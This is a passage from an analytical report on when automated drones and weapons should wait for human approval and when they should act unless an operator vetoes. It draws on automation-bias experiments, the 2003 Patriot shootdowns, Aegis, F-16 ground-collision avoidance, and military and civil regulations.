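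Kahn and colleagues' finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials is probably also misleading. Taken at face value, it would mean that undue distrust was far more common than automation bias. However, the trial counts (516 for cadets and 1,592 for the public) are about what one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected it.

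The experiment is more relevant to consent than to exception, because participants always had to give an answer and Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission. Participants also gave an initial answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them harder to mislead. A drone operator usually sees the machine's proposal first. A designer could have the operator judge first instead, but in the radar example a 10-second judgment would use up half the veto window.

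AI advice can also improve decisions made in a hurry. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI assistance improved military intelligence analysts' assessments under time pressure and brought their probability estimates closer to those of experts. It helped less when the information was ambiguous or contradictory, which is when a human check is most valuable. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) describes a simulated drone search for casualties in which participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with an AI assistant and generally found it reliable. The workload ratings are encouraging, but high trust in the assistant is useful only if people stop relying on it when it is wrong.

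### When linked tasks follow different rules

An operator can also fail to check a proposal because they misunderstand what the system will do with it. In the Air Force experiments that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, operators appeared to make mode errors of this kind, and to work more slowly, when assigning imaging tasks and changing routes had different levels of automation.

The settings for those two steps also affected image analysis, the most frequent task in the mission. Ruff and Calhoun think that high automation of the other steps left people more time for it. They also warn that adjusting automation finely from task to task could cancel the intended workload benefit. A designer therefore can't choose the best setting for each task separately and assume that the combination will be best.

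When a drone uses consent for some decisions and exception for others, the operator has to know which rule applies to each. Four kinds of decision with two possible rules each give 16 combinations. The operator has to learn only one of these if the rules are fixed, but has to know which one currently applies if they can change in flight. The experiments give most reason for caution about linked steps, such as choosing a target for the camera and changing the route to reach it, so it would make sense to put both under the same rule. Where the rules must differ, each request could state the default action, such as "turns in 20 seconds unless you stop it" or "will not release without approval".

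### Showing consequences, reasons and confidence

The 757 pilots had trouble with effects they didn't expect, so an obvious remedy is to show what a command will change alongside the command. Olson recommends displays that draw attention to changes, show what the automation will do next and why, and use graphics where the pilot would otherwise have to combine several numbers. For the drone with the radar ahead, the proposal could read "turn left, arrive three minutes late, miss the strike slot" instead of "turn left to avoid threat", so that the operator sees the unexpected effects in the proposal and doesn't have to work them out.

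Graphics alone may not be enough to help operators detect problems in a proposal. Olson and Sarter's experiment included both text and graphic displays, but Olson's summary of the thesis doesn't list display format among the factors that contributed to poor detection. A picture of the new route would not help an operator notice a deleted altitude restriction unless it also marked the deletion.

A request could also list what the planner left out. Olson cites an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which pilots often accepted risky routes from a planning aid that did not account for where a storm was heading. Such a route would look safe on a map, but with a line such as "storm movement not included", the operator would know what to check.

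Reasons for a proposal can help an operator judge it, but they take time to read. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed recorded search missions of about 90 seconds to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experienced viewers believed a person was there.

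In two other recordings, two drones reported events at the same time and one report was false. With short explanations, 64% of the online workers understood what both drones were doing, compared with 48% with detailed ones. Each worker saw only one of five recordings, so about 16 people saw each, and the difference is two or three people. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment can't establish this because every recording included some explanation.

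One drone interface gave a detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence was below a set threshold. This saves reading time, but the operator gets no detailed explanation when the software is confident and wrong. The interface also showed video frames beside the explanation so that viewers could check the evidence without searching the screen. A few viewers then looked at those frames instead of the live video, so they were checking the software's conclusion against evidence the software had selected.

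In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the confidence label described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when it said testing was still in progress. The public hardly responded to the label. The researchers had assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the adviser was no more likely to be right when it was labelled well tested. Following such a label makes sense if well-tested systems are right more often, but this result shows only that cadets noticed the label, not that it helped them catch errors.

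*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) tested a display with an AI system that was right 60% of the time. Participants agreed with the AI about 60% to 75% of the time without information about the state of the simulated world, and about 55% to 70% of the time with it. Those who could also interact with the measures used to rate each trajectory came closer to 60%. The researchers treated 60% as ideal, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether people agreed with the right proposals. Someone who accepted 60% of the proposals at random would make the right choice 52% of the time (36% correct acceptances plus 16% correct rejections).

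### Planted errors and fewer requests

Designers can measure checking more directly by inserting proposals they know to be wrong and counting how many the operator catches. This could also keep operators alert, since Lyell and Coiera found that people made fewer automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy varied. In a tissue-classification task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made people less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes as their own. Giving a warning takes less work than planting errors, but it doesn't measure how well operators check.

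Planted errors give only a rough estimate of an operator's detection rate unless there are many of them. If an operator catches 15 of 20, the measured rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. Each test also takes up the operator's time, and the drone must never carry out the planted action. Under management by exception, the software would have to cancel a planted action the operator missed when the countdown ends, because the drone would otherwise carry it out. Running most of these tests in a simulator or during quiet periods would be safer, although operators might then catch more errors than they would in a busy mission.

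Sending operators fewer requests at once may improve their checking more than improving each message would. When one drone in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's recordings reported an event, more than 80% of the online workers looked at its video or said they wanted to. When two drones reported events at the same time and one report was false, about 20% looked at both videos. In an earlier design exercise with 26 students, 83% could not understand or validate all the simultaneous events.

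False alarms add to the operator's workload. In simulations of *UAV-SwarmAgent*, the 2026 system that plans a search from one typed sentence, a mission returned a median of 37 camera frames for the operator to review. The median share of frames that showed the incident ranged from 57% for a wildfire to 95% for an oil spill. At those rates, 37 frames would include about 16 false alarms for the wildfire and 2 for the oil spill.

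Filtering the frames more strictly would reduce those false alarms but could hide real incidents. In 6 of the system's 11 failed missions, a drone flew over the incident but the software didn't report it. In the other 5, the planned route never passed over the incident. An operator who reviewed every returned frame perfectly would have missed all 11, though checking the planned route before take-off might have caught some of the 5 route failures.

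A limit on the request rate must also account for deadlines. The system could hold a proposed camera change for a minute while the operator deals with a threat, or combine three related route changes into one request. In the radar example, however, a 10-second delay would leave the operator only 10 of the 20 seconds to notice the request, judge it and answer.

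## Fielded systems that act unless stopped

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* describes both as failures of management by exception in which operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's choice. Official inquiries and later Army research support only part of that description. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and seem to have fired deliberately. The missiles that hit the F/A-18 launched by default, but the officer who set them off apparently didn't know they would launch.

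### How Patriot came to fire by default

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, which is management by consent. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator halts the engagement. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews can set the mode separately for each kind of threat. They can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

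*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are more numerous and harder to identify. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because engaging a ballistic missile was too complex and fast for a person to control each step. In 1992, Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, warned against relying on the mode but "got nowhere".

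The cost model supports automatic fire when missiles are common and a miss would be disastrous. In Iraq in 2003, however, missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks.

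### The Tornado

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The aircraft's identification system did not reply to an electronic query, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

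Several safeguards had failed together. The aircraft's identification system had a fault that the cockpit probably didn't display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's software looked for every type of anti-radiation missile in the world, so its criteria were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit. Scharre writes that the lieutenant in charge radioed other batteries to ask whether they saw the supposed missile. None did, but their radars may not have been positioned to detect it.

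The British inquiry's summary doesn't specify the firing mode. It calls the battery's operation "autonomous", but this means that the crew was cut off from its headquarters, not that the missile fired itself. Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), a presentation for an MIT course, says only that the shootdowns were "believed" to have happened in automatic mode. Hawley writes that a change made after the Tornado shootdown let the system "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that batteries had used that mode before. But Scharre describes a crew that weighed the decision and took the shot, and the Ministry of Defence also says the crew launched the missile. A deliberate launch is more likely, and it would make this a failure of management by consent.

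The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, including the missile's flight. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained crews to engage early and trust the system, and a crew that believes a missile is about to hit its radar has a strong reason not to wait.

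US Central Command also investigated and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's faulty transponder. The British inquiry agreed about the transponder fault but also listed Patriot's criteria, rules, training and communications as contributory factors.

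### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby, which let them track targets but not fire. Scharre adds that the Army ordered manual mode against anti-radiation missiles but kept automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

On 2 April, a battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher fired as soon as it became ready. Two missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to an aircraft carrier.

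Standby had turned management by exception into a form of consent, since nothing could fire until somebody lifted the hold. But the approval sounded like a preparatory step, and an officer gave it without meaning to authorize firing. This differs from Design C in the radar example, which can mislead an operator who stays silent.

Press reports made this point less clear. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The official summary, as quoted in NBC News Clone's republished story *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, says that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that soldiers violated the procedures for doing so. That wording is consistent with Hawley's account, in which the person who gave the order misunderstood it.

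Accounts also differ on what the radar detected. According to a summary described by The Washington Post, operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and each report made the others more confident. Hawley (2007) likewise wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the system had misclassified the aircraft. Ten years later, Hawley attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. In Scharre's account, which is the fullest, two Patriot radars probably interfered with each other and produced a track where there was nothing, and the interceptors then found White's jet nearby. The jet's identification signal was working, and Patriot correctly displayed the jet as an aircraft.

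If the later version is right, checking the jet's identity would not have saved it, because nobody had chosen it as a target. The operators needed to check whether the missile existed. Agreement between two batteries was also poor evidence of a missile if interference between their radars had created the track.

### Where the 15 seconds fit

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer's classification | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
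| Firing mode | Not stated by the British inquiry; disputed | Automatic, with launchers on standby |
| What led to the launch | The crew decided to engage | An order to bring launchers to ready |
| Time to prevent the launch | About one minute | No official figure |
| Fit with management by exception | Doubtful | Good, once the launchers were ready |

The 15-second window differs from the one minute reported by the British inquiry, and neither Hawley nor the published findings on the F/A-18 confirm it. It could still accurately describe Patriot's design for ballistic missiles. Bertuccelli allows 10 to 60 seconds for verifying and identifying a target, which covers both figures. *Automation Architecture* also says Patriot operators "did not veto the computer's solution". That omits the main problem in the F/A-18 case, which was that the director had removed the hold without expecting a launch.

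After the launch, the only remaining veto was to abort the missiles in flight. White's father said they hit less than ten seconds after White reported seeing them. In CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, he put the interval at about four seconds. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought this was unfair and a clear case of hindsight. The director would have had a few seconds to realise that the launch was a mistake and reject a track that two batteries had confirmed.

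The Defense Science Board and the Army researchers both recommended more operator control over Patriot. A clearly labelled approval step might have saved the F/A-18, but it would have done little for the Tornado if the Patriot crew had already made the decision to fire themselves. That crew needed better information, such as the missing codes and a link to headquarters, or training that included false alarms. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* reports that operational tests had revealed classification errors, but operators' training never included warnings about them.

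### Counting the errors but not the catches

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion, and two of these engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, gives 25% because it counts three incidents in 12. In the third, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it, so that incident is not evidence about Patriot's decisions to fire.

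Even the 18% error rate combines two classes of target. Ten of the 11 targets appeared as ballistic missiles, and one of those classifications was wrong. The other target, the Tornado, appeared as an anti-radiation missile. A designer who used the combined rate to choose one rule for both classes would overlook the computer's worse record on anti-radiation missiles, though a single case can't establish a rate. Because the sample is small, two errors in 11 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

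These figures count launches rather than all the engagements the system proposed. CBS News cites an Army report that "spurious" ballistic missiles appeared on Patriot screens throughout the theatre. The computers usually corrected themselves, and in one command post a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot. Investigators examined the two fatal launches closely, but there is no comparable public count of the false tracks that crews rejected. Two fatal launches could mean that crews caught half of the false tracks, if they rejected two, or 98% of them, if they rejected 98.

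Rare errors can also make up a large share of alarms when real threats are rare. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were 3 million observations and the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once per million, operators would see three false missiles beside the nine real ones. A quarter of their alarms would be wrong even though the computer had classified friendly aircraft correctly 99.9999% of the time.

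### A ship that keeps the key turned off

The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system also has a mode that fires unless somebody stops it, but crews use it differently. Scharre describes four settings. In the first three, including the misleadingly named "Auto SM", a person must act before the ship fires. Only "Auto-Special" fires without further approval, and captains reserve it for attacks with more incoming missiles than the crew can handle.

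A separate key can cut the power needed to launch. In a demonstration that Scharre watched, the crew kept this key off even with Auto-Special active, turned it on to allow one shot and turned it off again at once. The missile launched within seconds of the key being turned on. Like Patriot's standby, the key holds back automatic fire, but the Aegis crew knew that lifting the hold meant firing. Manual launches in the demonstration took less than a minute, so the crew would lose little by waiting unless several threats arrived together.

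Experience may matter as much as the key. Only the captain can activate Aegis's automatic rules or delegate that power in writing, and the captain in the demonstration had served for 18 years before commanding a ship. The officer who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

Human approval has also failed on Aegis ships. In 1988, the captain of the USS *Vincennes* ordered the shot that destroyed an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Scharre blames human error and argues that a system following well-written automatic rules would not have fired, since the airliner was on a commercial route and transmitting its identity. *Machine Failing* attributes more of the failure to the software. On one account, the system had automatically reassigned the airliner's track number, without an alert, to a Navy aircraft that was descending to land.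 This could explain why the crew believed the airliner was descending towards them.

Scharre wrote in 2018 that no similar accident had followed in almost thirty years. That record ended in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea within about a minute. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that the ship's command team could not help him regain it.

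### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Tornado might have survived if the crew had fired later. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began fielding in 2014, is designed to act late. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and waits until only an immediate recovery would clear the ground. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the recovery with a switch on the control stick, but the system doesn't request consent or give a countdown first.

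By 2019, the Air Force credited the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving about seven aircraft and eight pilots, and the total has risen since. Over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The system pulled the aircraft out automatically while the instructor was radioing the student to pull up.

Acting late reduces false alarms because pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. In an invented example, an aircraft descends at 150 metres per second and needs 450 metres to recover. The software could act at 450 metres without offering a veto. To give the pilot two seconds to veto the recovery, it would have to announce it at 750 metres, and to give five seconds, it would have to do so at 1,200 metres. In 1,000 dives below 1,200 metres, 900 pilots pull out above 750 metres, 99 pull out between 750 and 450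 metres, and one never does. The five-second window would therefore produce 999 false alarms, the two-second window 99, and acting at 450 metres none.

| Veto window | Height at announcement | Announcements | Unnecessary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1,200 m | 1,000 | 999 |
| 2 s | 750 m | 100 | 99 |
| None | 450 m | 1 | 0 |

In practice, errors in the map or the aircraft's position would add some unnecessary recoveries. The table also shows that the lowest false-alarm rate leaves no time for a veto. This aircraft would fall about 300 metres in the 2.05 seconds that helicopter pilots took to respond to collision alerts.

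A pilot's silence is also better evidence that the system should act than an operator's silence was for Patriot. A conscious pilot who sees the ground will normally pull up, so one who hasn't done so by the last moment has probably passed out, become disoriented or failed to notice. Unanswered proposals are therefore rarely wrong. A mistaken pull-up usually does little harm and a missed one usually kills the pilot, so acting by default is clearly better under the cost model.

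An unnecessary pull-up can be dangerous, for example in close formation or during an attack. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. Public tallies usually list the aircraft and pilots saved, but not the unwanted activations or hours flown. By contrast, Patriot's failures are well documented but its successful interventions are not.

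### Approval steps in current drones

Some attack drones used in Ukraine in 2025 combined management by consent and management by exception in a single attack. The pilot consented by selecting a target in the video. Software then steered the drone through the final approach, even if jamming cut the radio link, and the attack continued unless the pilot called it off. Once the link had failed, the pilot could no longer do so. If a civilian then walked up to the target, the drone would continue its attack based on the earlier approval.

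Makers of this guidance software advertise higher hit rates, which is plausible because pilots often lose their video signal close to the ground. But a hit rate only measures how often drones strike the selected target, not how often pilots select the wrong one or the software drifts to something else on the way.

Some interceptor drones divide the work similarly, with a pilot steering towards an incoming attack drone and software completing the chase. Wrongly attacking a target does much less harm if it is certain to be uncrewed, and failing to attack may let a warhead reach a city. The danger is that operators may be wrongly certain that nobody is on board, as Patriot's crews were.

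The US research agency DARPA tested control of a group of aircraft in its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment). In Arizona trials announced in 2018, one human mission commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft. The aircraft then divided up the work and searched for and engaged targets, against simulated air defences. When communications failed, they carried on according to the commander's earlier intent. The default was therefore to continue the mission, with approval covering a plan instead of each step. In its announcement, DARPA described this as a success but gave no figures for how often the commander rejected a proposal or how long answers took.

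In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a newer system, made by their own company, MSBAI, that is meant to control larger teams. Learned models propose actions, and separate fixed rules can block any that break a hard limit. The human "approves consequential actions" and can override the system. The automatic check works even when the operator is busy, but it can enforce only the limits that somebody has written down. It would not catch a cancelled target, for example, unless the cancellation also reached the software.

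Grosvenor and colleagues report that the software has coordinated teams of 200 aircraft, though so far only in simulation. Cadets needed 7.7 seconds to judge a new route. At that rate, one operator would take about 26 minutes to answer one request from each aircraft. A team that large can therefore work by consent only if very few actions count as consequential, or if one approval covers many aircraft.

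## Which decisions are given which rule

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons and the main civil drone regulations settle much of the choice between management by consent and management by exception, although they don't use those terms. They do so by determining who selects a target, when a pilot may refuse a manoeuvre and how many aircraft one person may supervise.

### The Pentagon's line between selecting and firing

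The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires armed systems to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define an appropriate level or require anyone to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

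The directive mainly distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator, and it counts as autonomous even if the operator can override it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse these categories.

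The categories "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" don't match management by exception and management by consent exactly. A weapon that picks its own targets and fires unless somebody objects is autonomous. But a semi-autonomous weapon may control the "timing of when to fire", as long as an operator chose the target. In the MIT simulation, the computer released bombs on targets in the strike plan unless the operator vetoed them. If an operator had selected those targets, a real weapon of this design could count as semi-autonomous, although it fires by default.

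Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised defences from this review if they engage materiel (equipment, not people) and protect crewed platforms or staffed installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Testing, legal review and the requirement for human judgment still apply. Operators must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive sets no minimum time for them to intervene.

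Restricting targets to materiel protects people less than it seems to, because a crewed aircraft is also materiel. Both crewed aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 would have counted as materiel.

A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, and it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical. An armed escort could fire by default to protect an empty drone, without senior review, even when there was time to ask for consent. The case for acting by default is weaker here, because a missed action would mean losing an uncrewed vehicle.

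Another provision requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its engagement within a time and area consistent with the operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator, so if the operator doesn't respond, the attack ends once those limits have passed. The screen must also make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Design C in the radar example would fail that requirement if its request looked like an ordinary request for approval.

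The directive may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies under a "compressed" schedule.

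The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Management by exception could meet that definition if the veto works. A Senate committee has also proposed rules that emphasise human judgment but urge the military to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

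### What states and the Red Cross agree on

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. On 4 September 2026, its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible future agreement. These include a requirement for human control and judgment, but the elements are not binding, and their wording allows either management by consent or management by exception.

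The *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". During the final session, the phrase became "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week, shows continued disagreement. Italy described human control as direct or indirect. Russia wanted each state to decide on its forms and methods, while Austria insisted that humans always remain in control. Austria also complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment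 and control.

That guidance matters because a general duty of control doesn't determine whether an operator must approve a strike or only needs a chance to stop it. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a new treaty, reported that over 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. A Reuters report in ThePrint listed Russia and the United States among the opponents of new binding rules. The group left the next step to the existing treaty's review conference in November 2026.

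The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts more weight on what a weapon may attack. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or air-defence radars. It also defended the draft's ban on using autonomous weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects.

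Under this proposal, an autonomous weapon might be allowed to attack the radar in the earlier example, but not a soldier, however long the veto window was. It also could not attack a civilian lorry that an army had borrowed, although the lorry might count as materiel under the American exemption. The proposal reduces wrongful actions by limiting which targets the weapon may attack, which works even if the operator is too busy to respond. But a system can still misidentify a target, for example by mistaking an airliner for a bomber.

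### Vetoes too short to use and approvals that come too late

Critics of short veto windows argue that people can't control a decision they have no time to judge. Even a simple route check took cadets several seconds, and someone supervising a weapon may have to check the target's identity, the latest orders and whether civilians are nearby. A short window can make operators answerable for an outcome they have no realistic chance to prevent, as the tactical director in the F/A-18 case found.

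Supporters of automatic defence can answer that careful approval is useless if it comes after the missile hits. Suppose eight missiles appear together 20 kilometres from a ship and approach at 300 metres per second. The ship's interceptors travel at 600 metres per second and must meet the missiles at least 3 kilometres from the ship, so the last useful launch is about 52 seconds after the missiles appear. If the radar needs 10 seconds to establish the tracks and the operator needs 8 seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve five shots in time, and the ship doesn't fire at the other three missiles.

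This example is a strong argument against requiring a separate approval for each missile, but a weaker one against consent itself, because the operator could approve fire against the whole group in 8 seconds. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon already allows an operator to select a particular group of targets, such as one flight of enemy aircraft. However, a mistaken group approval applies to every track in the group, which could include a nearby friendly aircraft. Group approval also doesn't help against a missile that first appears ten seconds from impact.

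In that last case, real control depends mostly on the decision to switch on the automatic mode and on the limits set beforehand, as it does on Aegis ships. A designer could therefore ask whether the system would be acceptable with no veto, since a veto window too short to use does not make an unacceptable system acceptable. Patriot's automatic mode in Iraq would probably have failed this test, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

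Institutions can also distort the comparison by recording only one kind of error. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to log delayed or denied requests to employ counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction". The memo concerns administrative approvals, not decisions to fire. But an organisation that keeps such a log without also recording wrongful actions will tend to overestimate the harm of waiting relative to the harm of acting wrongly.

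### Collision avoidance and the duty to comply

Civil aviation already limits the pilot's discretion when time is short. International procedures require airline pilots to follow a collision-avoidance resolution advisory immediately, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This is formally management by consent, because the aircraft doesn't manoeuvre until the pilot acts. On some Airbus airliners, the autopilot can fly the advisory unless the pilot disconnects it, which is closer to management by exception.

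Pilots have a duty to comply because the two aircraft's systems coordinate their advice so that one climbs while the other descends. A veto that looks harmless from one cockpit can therefore cause a collision even when the other pilot responds correctly. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a Russian crew descended on a controller's instruction although its system had advised a climb. The other aircraft was descending on its own system's advice, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

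Remote pilots have more discretion while the other aircraft is still some way off. DO-365, the detect-and-avoid standard from the US standards body RTCA, provides for a caution roughly a minute before the aircraft come too close, and a more urgent warning roughly half a minute before. The pilot normally agrees a manoeuvre with air traffic control after a caution, but responds to a warning by manoeuvring first and then informing the controller.

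A remote pilot can neither approve nor veto a manoeuvre if the radio link has failed. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for larger drones, therefore allows automatic as well as manual responses. The case for an automatic default is strongest when the link is down, because a drone that waits for approval then won't manoeuvre at all. The evidence is less clear when the link is working. In a helicopter simulation, automatic manoeuvres were not visibly safer than those flown by pilots who responded in about two seconds.

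### How many civil drones one person may supervise

US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, allow a pilot to fly only one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. Drone light shows use such waivers to fly hundreds of drones at once. They can do this because the operator approves the whole choreography before take-off and, during the show, mainly has to decide whether to stop it.

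In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a broader set of rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. These would replace the remote pilot with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who oversee highly automated aircraft. A company delivering packages under the simpler of two forms of authorisation could have up to 100 active drones. That limit applies to the company's fleet and isn't evidence that one person can safely supervise 100 aircraft. A final rule may differ.

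European rules depend more on the individual operation. Under Regulation 2019/947, operators of riskier flights need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. One of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's ready-made assessments, PDRA-G01, allows each pilot only one aircraft at a time. An operator who wants one person to supervise several aircraft has to make a separate safety case, which would have to cover what happens when two drones need help at the same time. This requirement is sensible because pilots in the NASA experiment took about twice as long to answer the second of two simultaneous alerts.

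The European regulation also calls a civil flight autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene, which excludes a drone that changes its route by default while a pilot can still stop it. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes those that select and attack targets while an operator can still stop them. A requirement for "autonomous" drones written for one field could therefore be applied to the wrong systems in the other.

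### PACT contracts and NATO's scales

Robert Taylor and colleagues at Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency developed Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), a scheme for fast-jet cockpits that assigns a rule to each task. Its six levels are easier to apply here than Sheridan and Verplank's ten, because most of PACT's levels describe how authority passes between the pilot and the computer.

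| PACT level | What the computer does | If the pilot says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Under command | Leaves the task to the pilot | No automatic action |
| At call | Gives advice on request | No automatic action |
| Advisory | Offers advice | No automatic action |
| In support | Offers advice and acts if the pilot authorises it | No automatic action |
| Direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | The action goes ahead |
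| Automatic | Acts, though the pilot can interrupt | The action goes ahead |

In PACT, "in support" is management by consent and "direct support" is management by exception. The pilot agrees to a contract for each task before the mission, when there is no countdown. The computer might have direct support for defensive countermeasures, for example, but only an advisory role for weapons. PACT doesn't specify how long a pilot should get to revoke an action, or which level suits which task.

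NATO's standard for drone control systems, STANAG 4586, has five levels of interoperability, ranging from receiving a drone's data indirectly to controlling everything, including launch and recovery. These levels determine which control station may command the aircraft or its sensors, not whether the aircraft waits for approval.

A 2004 study by NATO's industrial advisory group proposed four levels of autonomy: remotely controlled, automated, autonomous with fixed rules, and autonomous with rules the system can modify through learning. These levels describe how the drone produces its behaviour. A drone at either autonomous level could still wait for consent before every turn. A contract that specifies only a NATO level therefore leaves out the default action, which the designer has to specify separately.

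### Rules that change with workload

Some designs give the machine more authority when the operator becomes busy. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) tested a related idea by turning on an automatic target-recognition aid when operators were missing too many changes on a map. Operators noticed more changes with this aid than with no aid or with one that came on regardless of their performance. But the aid took over part of the work, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when high workload instead changes the operator's silence from refusal to approval.

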